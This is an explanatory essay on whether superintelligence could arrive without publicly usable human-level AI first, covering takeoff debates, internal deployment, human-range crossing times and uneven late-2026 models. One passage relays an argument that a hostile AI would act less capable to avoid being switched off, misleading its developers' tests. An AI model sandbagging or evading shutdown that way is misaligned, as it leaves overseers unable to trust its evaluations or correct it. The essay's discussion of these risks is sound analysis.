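# Can superintelligence arrive without passing through deployable human-level systems?

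## What the question asks and how the middle stage could be missing

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence usually assume that companies will first build and sell AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do. People would then work with it for some years and learn from its occasional failures. Only after that would anyone build a superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual field.

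The middle stage matters for both safety and who controls the outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which recounts the best-known arguments about how suddenly AI will advance, describes the benefits of a gradual approach. Everyone could see that something enormous was happening, researchers could test systems slightly below human ability and watch how they respond, and there would be time to involve governments. Without the middle stage, researchers would have to finish all the safety work beforehand, with no trial and error. Alexander also notes that a gradual approach has the drawback of leaving the outcome to the usual muddle of competing companies and states. If the advance were sudden, whoever got there first would decide the outcome, and a careful developer in that position could do everything right without lobbying anybody.

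Whether superintelligence could arrive without deployable human-level systems coming first is a separate question from whether it is possible or how soon it might come. People who agree on those two questions still disagree about this one.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence above is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group that worked through Bostrom's book on the subject, gives his definition as an intellect far beyond human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Stockfish, the top chess program, plays far better than any person but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. *The Problem* (2025) is an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. Its definition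 is slightly stricter, requiring the AI to surpass humans substantially in everything, including economic and military matters.

Nobody has announced such a system, so any example is hypothetical. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a million very fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that can share thoughts directly. They may know nothing about cryptocurrency at first if their training didn't cover it. After a day of reading about it and experimenting with the code, they would understand it more deeply than any living expert.

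A human-level system can do most of the intellectual work that a skilled person can do, at comparable quality. A firm could use one for almost any desk job, such as accounting, drafting contracts or writing software, and get work about as good as its current staff's. Real systems may never fit this definition neatly. MIRI expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, so "human level" describes a rough range of ability at best.

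A system is deployable if it is reliable, safe and cheap enough for people outside the developer to use broadly. The office program just described would not be deployable if it sent one in every five hundred payments to a stranger, or if it cost ten times as much as the staff.

Public release means making a system available to users outside the developer, with or without restrictions. A chatbot that anyone can open counts, and so does a medical model offered to twenty hospitals under contract. Internal deployment means using a system only inside the company that built it, for example to do its research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and treats this as an early sign of where internal deployment leads.

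Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on his takeoff chapter, lists decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. If the first human-level system ran in January 2030 and a superintelligence ran in March 2031, the takeoff would have lasted fourteen months, which is moderate.

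The speed of takeoff does not determine what the public sees. A developer could in principle take five years to pass through the middle stage in secret. A takeoff lasting one weekend could still come after decades in which everybody used somewhat weaker AI.

### Four ways to miss the stage

One more word is useful here. A forerunner is a weaker system of the same kind that exists before the powerful one, as older chess programs existed before Stockfish. The middle stage goes missing if any of these is true:

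1. Nobody ever builds a human-level forerunner.
2. A developer builds one, but it is too unreliable, unsafe or costly to use.
3. A developer builds one that works and keeps it inside the company.
4. A developer releases one, but for too short a time to matter.

Suppose an imaginary company, Tarn, switches on a superintelligence in June 2031. In the usual story, Tarn finished a human-level system in early 2028 and began selling it that summer, so offices and hospitals had about three years to use it. The alternatives keep the June 2031 date but change what came before it.

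If there is no forerunner, Tarn spends 2028 to 2030 on a learning method that does worse than ordinary chatbots at everything anyone would pay for. In May 2031 the engineers fix the last problem with it and start a training run. Partway through the run, the system is at about human level for an afternoon, but nobody stops to use it. Byrnes would not rule out something this abrupt, where a new kind of AI becomes obviously relevant and then superintelligent within the same week, during a single training run. An outsider looking for signs of it in April 2031 would find some papers on toy problems and perhaps an order for chips. Historians could make sense of those afterwards, but they would find no record of people working with a human-level system.

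Next, suppose the human-level system exists in early 2028 but is unfit for use. It drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer does, except that one contract in forty contains a clause nobody asked for. Tarn tries it with six law firms, the firms send it back, and Tarn goes on improving the method until 2031. Outsiders could find pilot agreements, complaints, test results and maybe a lawsuit. But people would take the product's failure as evidence that the technology is overrated, even though it had only one fault left to fix before it could replace the lawyers.

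Law can have the same effect as bad engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has long argued that takeoff will be sudden, has said in earnest that a world-ending AI might arrive before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car. His reason, as Alexander relays it, is that only the car needs government approval. In that case, the record would be in a regulator's files, which outsiders might well be able to read.

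Or the 2028 system works well, and Tarn uses it only internally. Several thousand copies do the company's research, and each version helps build the next until June 2031. The record is complete, possibly including logs of what every copy did, but only Tarn has it. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the electricity bill, a headcount too small for the output, or an employee who talks. Stix and colleagues think companies will likely use a growing number of their most capable systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire working lives. They propose that companies document these systems before using them and share the documents with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Such a rule would at least let some people outside Tarn see part of its record.

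In the last variant, Tarn holds the system back until March 2031 and then sells it to everybody. The release is fully public, with reviews, newspaper columns and millions of conversations, but all of this happens within three months of the end. Whether that is too short depends on what the time is needed for. An alarming incident can happen on the first day and lead the news that evening. A hospital may need more than three months just to buy software, and even more time to learn where it fails. A legislature usually takes longer still.

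Outsiders can't tell the first and third variants apart until the final day. Whether Tarn has no forerunner or has a very good one that it keeps secret, someone following the news in May 2031 sees a quiet company with nothing to sell. So the absence of a product is poor evidence that nothing capable exists. Even an inspector inside the building might be misled. In Alexander's account, Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with hostile goals would do best to act less capable for a while if it expected people to switch it off once they learned how capable it was. Tarn's own tests would then show a mediocre system, and its managers would sincerely believe that they had nothing worth releasing.

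### Where the question comes from

The question took shape in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment of transition. He thought the first human-like machines would probably be digital copies of human brains. In his scenario, capable machines would already be widespread just before superintelligence arrived, and the gains would be spread over many owners.

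Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to arrive in a world that had hardly changed. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described an AI that at some point becomes able to keep improving itself and then gains vastly in ability, fast by human standards. Hanson later restated this as the claim that a cheap and unnoticed "small project machine in a basement" could become able to take over the world in, say, a weekend. That goes further than Yudkowsky had, since he allowed that the gain could take two years and wrote that this would not harm his core argument.

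Hanson replied in the comments that if the process took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A two-year process may well include a middle stage that the public would miss only because the project was kept secret. So even in 2008, the argument for a surprise rested partly on secrecy as well as on how intelligence works.

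Hanson and Yudkowsky also estimated the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky's figure is only a lower bound, so the gap between their estimates could be much wider.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dispute to a larger audience and described several scenarios. In a slow takeoff, people have time to adapt and respond. In a fast one, Bostrom wrote, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and humanity's fate depends on preparations already made. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff but thought the faster ones deserved serious attention.

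In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), argued for a gradual takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano expected the world to be visibly in upheaval before superintelligence, because weaker systems would already have transformed it. The essay made this testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Christiano therefore expected several years of growth at more than six times today's rate. Alexander reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

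### Where things stand in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. Most use language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of human text, for tasks such as writing, programming and studying. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released.

Taken literally, the claim that nothing broadly useful will be public before superintelligence is therefore already false for language models. If someone builds a superintelligence out of them next year, roughly one person in eight will have used its predecessors. The jump from "nearly powerless" that Hanson and Yudkowsky gave odds on can no longer happen with language models.

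Wide use doesn't show that the middle stage has arrived, since a system can be useful to a billion people and still fall short of human level. Byrnes's test in 2025 was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention, and Byrnes judged existing systems nowhere near that. World output is also not close to doubling in four years, which is Christiano's marker. In late 2026, the world has far more AI than the basement story allowed for, but far less economic upheaval than the gradual story places just before superintelligence. It is still unclear how AI will get from here to superintelligence, and it could yet skip the middle stage.

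The middle stage could be missing if the paradigm, or basic way of building AI, changes. If superintelligence comes from some method other than training on human text, today's chatbots are not its forerunners, and their popularity is no evidence that its real forerunners will be useful. Byrnes expects this to happen in a world where language models are cheap, widespread and taken for granted.

The middle stage could also be missing for the public, without any new method, if developers go from human-level systems to superintelligence in private. This depends partly on the release lag, the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and a comparable one being public. If the lag stays constant, the public has human-level systems before superintelligence exists for the length of the takeoff (the time from the first human-level system to superintelligence) minus the lag. With a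 takeoff of fourteen months and a lag of four, that is ten months. If the takeoff lasts only three months, the same lag leaves the public no time with human-level systems. The lag may also grow, for instance if developers come to think that their best models are too dangerous to release.

A developer might also plan a straight shot, which means building superintelligence first and selling no intermediate products. Other companies would still sell their systems, so the public would know a good deal about AI in general but almost nothing about this developer's systems. Rivals' products would give a fair idea of what the developer had if its methods resembled theirs, but very little if it had found a different method.

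## Whether human level is a distinct stage

Whether the public can use human-level AI depends partly on how long AI stays at that level. Some of the people who began this debate expect it to stay there only briefly. Human level stands out to us because we are human, and they see nothing that would slow a machine's progress there. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares AI to a train that will probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station.

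### The argument for passing straight through

The argument assumes that the distance from an average person to a genius is small on an absolute scale of intelligence, and that nothing in the engineering makes AI progress stop within that range.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the village idiot and Einstein are "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general", since human brains share nearly the same design. Most people picture the two at opposite ends of the scale. If AI moves along Yudkowsky's much longer scale at a steady pace, it will look stupid for decades and then pass everybody in a short time. The discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* says this matters in practice because the width of the human range determines how much time separates AI that can affect the economy from AI that can threaten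 humanity's existence.

MIRI argues that AI developers don't face some of the limits that held back the human brain. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the canal can't widen much before walking upright becomes difficult. A developer who wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, so a program that reasoned only as well as a good scientist would probably reason much faster.

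Bostrom describes human level as a point that a machine passes without pausing. In a passage that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes in order to criticise, a machine reaches "approximate parity with this human baseline", keeps improving, matches all of humanity combined, and then surpasses it.

The similarity of human brains is weaker evidence for a narrow range of human ability than it looks. Human bodies share a design too, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. People also differ a lot in intellectual performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

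But these differences don't prove that the human range is hard for AI to cross. Every generation carries new harmful mutations, so some of the variation among people probably comes from small faults. Breaking a random part can make a car worse, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to design a better one. AI Impacts concludes that variation among people is a poor guide to the pace of AI for either side of the debate.

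### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom also gave a formula for the speed of the crossing:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, including any effort by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further bit of improvement takes.

Suppose that the human range runs from 100 to 120 on some scale, and that Tarn, the imaginary company from earlier, has 200 researchers. If each further point takes 400 researcher-months of work, progress is 200 ÷ 400, or half a point a month. Crossing the human range then takes 40 months, which is long enough to sell several generations of product.

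The crossing would be fast if Tarn set 3,800 copies of the system to work when it reached 100, each doing as much as one researcher. Total effort would then be 4,000 researcher-months every month. Progress would be 4,000 ÷ 400, or ten points a month, so the crossing would take two months. It would take less time if the copies got better at research along the way.

We can't tell from the formula which case to expect. If the easy improvements have run out by then and each point takes 8,000 researcher-months, the same 4,000 workers are back to half a point a month, and the crossing again takes 40 months. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near human level, but nobody has measured it there because no such system exists yet.

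The example also shows that a "narrow" human range has to mean one that takes little work to cross. Twenty points at 400 researcher-months each come to 8,000 researcher-months, and only that total affects the crossing time. If someone redrew the scale so that the human range covered 200 points, each point would take a tenth of the work and the crossing would take just as long. So a diagram that puts Einstein next to the village idiot helps only if the distance between them represents the work of getting from one to the other. AI Impacts tries to use "narrow" this way, by asking how hard it is to build a machine at each level.

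### How long machines took on single tasks

For some tasks, we can date when AI entered and left the human range. Chess has the best record because players are rated on a common scale called Elo, where a beginner has about 800 points and the best human ever reached 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to around 1957, when the first complete chess program appeared and already played like a beginner. The crossing ended about 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and overtook every human. The computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 doesn't mark the end, because winning one match doesn't make a machine the stronger player overall.

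Go was much harder for computers, and programs took over 30 years to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts them above beginners by 1987 and above the best player in 2017. Draughts programs took around forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that bots for that video game took about 21 years to get from beginner to a high professional level. Outside games, programs that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs started just below expert level and still took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

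These numbers seem to conflict with Yudkowsky's argument. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander found Grace's evidence "overall very convincing" but tried to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument, which still seemed to him like common sense.

In image recognition, by contrast, programs took less time to cross the human range than to reach it. In the ImageNet test, a program is given a photograph and makes five guesses at what is in it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the human range at the median error rate of five untrained people, which was 19%. The top is the 5.1% error rate of a person who had studied the categories. The best program's error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015, so programs crossed the whole range in three years, after taking at least 14 to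 reach the bottom of it.

The range of human skill covers nearly all of the early history of computer chess but only a small part of the history of computer vision. Practice is one plausible reason for the difference. Almost everyone spends their whole life looking at things, so their skill levels end up similar, whereas some people have played chess for thirty years and others never have. Most skilled jobs take years to learn, so they look more like chess. Abilities that most people pick up without much training, such as common sense, may behave more like vision.

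Some of the data is rough. The chart behind the early chess ratings gives no sources, and a sample of five people is small. But an error of five years either way would hardly matter in a total of 49 years.

More importantly, a calendar date reflects both halves of Bostrom's formula, the effort applied and the difficulty of the problem. Few people wrote chess programs in the 1960s, and their computers were tiny. Had they been as numerous and well funded as today's AI developers, computers might have mastered chess much sooner, even though the problem was just as hard. Progress does look faster in a more recent case. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs in six months, though only at the game's base difficulty, which is well short of the top of human skill.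 AI Impacts also warns that past times to cross the human range will be less informative if AI starts to improve itself.

### Human level as a checkpoint

MIRI draws the opposite lesson from games. It says that within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. This is compatible with Grace's thirty years, because programs spent most of that time getting from beginner to strong amateur. The top of the range is the part that matters here, since a human-level system has to match skilled people. But chess doesn't fit MIRI's pattern even at the top. The machine Belle earned a master's title in 1983, and Rybka came 23 years later.

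In Go, an AI system passed the level of the best human players within a single training run. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of the game but no human games to learn from. It learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. After about 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. After three days it beat that version 100 games to none.

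AlphaZero, which came out later that year, used a more general form of the same method. In chess, it went from random moves to surpassing Stockfish in about four hours. Its rating was a little under 3,500 on its creators' chart, about 600 points above the highest human rating ever. With that gap, the stronger player can expect to score roughly 97% of the points. The field had taken 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, more than a hundred thousand times as long as AlphaZero took.

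At some point in those four hours, AlphaZero played about as well as a good club player, and a little later about as well as a grandmaster. These stages existed only as checkpoints, which are copies of a program saved during training. An engineer could have sold one, but there was no reason to when a far better version would be ready within hours. If general AI ever trains like this, the world would get no human-level system unless somebody stopped the run to make one.

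Both programs had a perfect simulator of their whole world and a clear result after every game. Work such as accounting can't be simulated millions of times to see which careers end well. Byrnes nevertheless uses AlphaZero as an analogy for how a future AI might learn, but that is a claim about a new paradigm.

People had also been playing against weaker Go programs for decades. The first dates from 1968, and by the time of AlphaGo there were commercial programs and an online server where bots played against people. AlphaGo was a large leap, but Alexander notes that Go engines had improved fairly gradually before it. So the winning program had many forerunners, even though it passed through human level within hours.

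Still, ordinary players could not get a Go program of professional strength until a superhuman one already existed. The programs on sale in 2015 played like strong amateurs, and DeepMind never sold AlphaGo. Go is a small example of a field in which the public skipped the stage of skilled professionals, despite the field's long public history.

A single training run would have to start well below skilled people and finish well above them for human level to be only a checkpoint. Language models haven't followed this pattern so far. Their developers release new versions every few weeks or months, each somewhat better than the last, so no single run covers the whole human range.

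### Whether any system is ever "at" human level

The discussion so far assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale, which the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is wrong. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are vast numbers of goals and environments and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally sensible scoring systems could give the same AI very different levels of "general intelligence". AI is also likely to be what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

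The models of late 2026 fit this description well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Linford's *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for everyday tasks.

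Real jobs show the unevenness better than benchmarks do. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect from employees. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, but staff would have sent back any of this work if a person had submitted it.

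Some of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were odd for a system so good at mathematics. When it ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

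Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

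AI scores lower on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, that an AI completes well enough for a paying client to accept. The best result was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

People disagree about whether these models count as human-level. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost AGI (artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about human level), or "jagged AGI". The definition used here requires a system to do most of a skilled person's intellectual work at comparable quality, and Epoch's results suggest that the models still don't meet it. The ranking of the models also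 changes with the subject. In the breakdown by Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 in software engineering.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for AI to act just like us may be caught off guard, because an AI could get far past us without ever having a human's particular mix of strengths and weaknesses. That seems right, but the objection to a single scale of intelligence is a bigger problem for "human level" than for superintelligence. To call a system with uneven abilities human-level, someone has to decide how much brilliant mathematics makes up for a badly planned experiment. A system that is far ahead of the best people at nearly everything ranks above them however you weigh the tasks. Chilson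 and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is coming, and think it likelier that people will stay ahead at some things.

### Filling the last gaps

If today's models are already superhuman at some things, perhaps superintelligence will arrive when their worst skill reaches human level, because all their other skills would be far ahead by then. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* discusses this idea using self-driving cars. By the time a car is safe enough to drive everywhere, it may be much better than any person at noticing bicycles.

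AI Impacts does not find the argument very convincing. New technology rarely has to replace a person all at once, because people can use it for what it does well and do the rest themselves. For years, drivers have used computers to navigate while still steering themselves. Speed at making decisions is an exception, because people can't benefit from it if they have to make the decisions themselves.

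A hypothetical research project shows how much this exception could matter. Suppose people would need 100 days for it, with 90 spent on calculation and programming and 10 on deciding what to test and what the results mean. An AI that does the first part 100 times faster cuts those 90 days to 0.9, and the whole project to 10.9. If a new version can also do the deciding 100 times faster, the project takes one day, so filling that single gap makes the research about eleven times faster.

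But the project was already nine times faster before that happened. The company would have had an extremely useful system that still needed supervision, and if it sold the system, everyone else would have had one too. If the gaps closed one by one, people would have years of experience with something close to "human-level AI", even though no system would fit that description.

Some evidence suggests that AI is taking over skilled work gradually. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates this step. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen a few points at a time. If this continues, AI will go from doing some of a skilled person's work to doing most of it, but people won't agree on when the change happened. The human-level stage would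 be real but have no clear start, so a law meant to take effect when human-level AI arrives might never take effect.

Worryingly, many of the gaps may have the same cause. In the Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. Generalizing, which means applying what you learned in one situation to a new one, would help with planning an experiment and noticing that something had gone wrong in it. Epoch's models did worst on this sort of open-ended work, which fits Sutskever's diagnosis but doesn't prove it.

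If a single underlying weakness keeps models from doing a whole job, a single advance could fix it. The public would then have had plenty of experience with flawed assistants and almost none with systems that can do a whole job. Staff at Epoch, for example, might send back all of the models' research plans one month and find the next month that a new model's plans were better than their own.

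## The case for a new kind of AI with no useful forerunners

Steven Byrnes also thinks that today's models share one deep weakness, but he doesn't think anyone can fix it in a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning program, one that works more like the human brain and won't be much use until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead treat language models as already on a smooth path to superintelligence.

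His argument has five premises:

1. A fairly simple learning algorithm for general intelligence exists, and the human cortex runs it.
2. Language models lack this algorithm and will never reach superintelligence.
3. The new kind of AI won't learn by imitating human text, so making it useful at all will be almost as hard as making it superintelligent.
4. Once it does anything impressive, the remaining work will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, over 0 to 2 years.
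5. Training it will take about one consumer graphics card.

Byrnes guesses that this AI is 5 to 25 years away. He says he won't use the essay to defend his claims about language models and graphics cards, and one commenter complained that the most controversial parts rest only on his intuition. He says much more about the brain.

### A simple algorithm in the cortex

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns from experience. If so, the brain doesn't need separate learning algorithms for seeing, talking and doing algebra.

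He has two reasons to think the algorithm is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. And little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans, with a single brain design, invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious use on the African savannah.

A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects a single AI design to learn new jobs in the same way. He says that people who focus on language models instead imagine preparing an AI to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, though human owners learn the trade without either.

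Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear years after they first became possible, but he lists a few that did, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. His best example comes from statistics, where researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. This example is stronger because the statisticians were working on the problem the whole time, while suitcase makers may never have thought about wheels. Neuroscientists are in a similar position now, with dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers do and only toy simulations built on them.

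Another objection, from a commenter, is that newer designs such as Mamba and xLSTM roughly match the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but don't substantially beat it. This suggests that they all run into the same limit and that most progress comes from making models bigger. The commenter thinks the transformer and its training method may already be the simple core that Byrnes is looking for, and also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote that "ML models have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

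One reply is that the limit may come from the approach these designs share. That seems right, since a program that learned in some other way might not hit the same limit. The transformer also beat the previous standard design by a wide margin, which grew as models got larger. But that improvement didn't suddenly produce superintelligence. It took five years to get from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and people used many weaker models along the way.

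A commenter who had modelled another part of the brain doubted that the cortex is the missing piece. On this view, the cortex, roughly like a transformer, builds a model of the world by predicting it, and language models mainly lack the structures beneath the cortex. The first human-level AI would then be a language model with some extra parts, and its forerunners would be the chatbots that people already use. Byrnes instead thinks that AI researchers already know about the other useful ingredients, such as learning from rewards, and that the cortex has the one they lack.

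The genome argument also drew objections. By one commenter's figure, only about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain, but that doesn't necessarily make the design easy to understand. Compressed data looks like noise, and a megabyte of it could hold many separate ideas. Another suggestion was that some of the design comes from the machinery of the cell and the womb. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too, and that nobody needs to copy the whole brain, since part of it does things like control which muscles contract when a person vomits.

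A harder problem is how much a brain has to learn after birth. One commenter argued that even a perfect copy of the algorithm would be useless without roughly 5 to 15 years of upbringing, and said they knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without any grammatical language to copy. He also said a programmer could give the program a good enough upbringing with some simulated blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube.

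The Nicaraguan children had each other, so they don't show what a brain can do alone. Still, most of what people have learned over the centuries is now online, and a program that learned as well as a bright child could read it far faster. The need for an upbringing might delay such a program by some months, but a delay of decades seems unlikely.

### Whether language models have a ceiling

During the main part of its training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in human text, and it picks up a great deal of human knowledge very quickly. Byrnes thinks this training also limits how capable language models can become, since it's unclear how imitation could take them much beyond what people already know. He expects no later addition to get them to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever".

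But developers now supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever worked. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimated that even if reinforcement learning used half of the computing power in training, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model takes in. He also noted that the notes models write while solving problems are still mostly readable. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so if reinforcement learning had transformed the models, their notes should have drifted towards gibberish.

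He illustrates the point with made-up numbers. Suppose a random program has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of solving some problem. Imitation raises this to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation has doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement learning only about 10 times.

Counted this way, most of a model's ability does seem to come from imitation. But nobody would pay for a program that works once in a thousand tries, so the last ten doublings of the success rate are decisive for a customer, as Byrnes agrees. We also can't infer an ability's limit from its source. Further reinforcement learning could add only a little information and still take a model well past human experts in fields where a program can check the answers.

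So far, there is little sign of a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of ability it examined. The cause was reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and which developers usually train with reinforcement learning.

Mathematics is a more awkward case for Byrnes. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time even with fame and a million dollars on offer. He suggested that the proof might be elegant and just hard to find. He didn't predict that language models would fail to find it, but he expected them to remain helpful research tools, comparable to Google or a code editor.

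In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding result on a related problem. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude spent a day and a half on this and coordinated about 60 copies of itself. The staff's prompts were surprisingly casual. They asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem and told it to "believe in yourself" after an initial run failed. The hypothesis itself was proved three months later. "Research tool" no longer seems an adequate description of a system that can produce new mathematics in response to such encouragement.

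Byrnes gave a partial answer before the proof came out, in the comments on his July post. He observed that mathematicians can usually understand an AI's result using concepts they already have. He compared this to learning a stranger's name and contrasted it with building modern number theory, which took people about 200 years. He still believed that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He appears not to have revised this view since November.

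He also admitted that he finds it tricky to get concrete predictions from this supposed limit. That is a weakness, because almost any new result is compatible with a limit that nobody can locate. His older test of building a billion-dollar company is more useful. No AI has passed it, and Epoch's staff were still rejecting the models' research work in November. So the claim that language models have a ceiling is less plausible than it was in 2025, but nobody has refuted it.

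### Language models as the inventors

Language models might also find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes doubts it, but he isn't sure he would care if they did. He thinks the serious danger starts once the new kind of AI exists, whoever invents it.

A language model that could invent a new basis for AI would be doing the work of an exceptional scientist, so the middle stage, a system at or near human level, would exist before superintelligence did. Axios reports that Tom Brown, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects models that "could be once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields" within about a year. If Anthropic released such a model, the public would have access to a system at that stage. People would still have no experience with the new kind of AI, though, and safety methods that worked on language models might fail on it.

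The new paradigm could also arrive as a series of additions to language models. One ability they lack is continual learning, which means learning permanently from experience. A new employee can remember a mistake for years, but a language model usually retains nothing from a conversation unless someone saves notes for it or trains it again. Byrnes believes that a model can't learn to do this by imitation. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* was more hopeful, thinking that developers had probably made more progress on this than on the other commonly named obstacles, though they were still far from solving it. If progress stays gradual, each improvement could reach the public in an ordinary product update.

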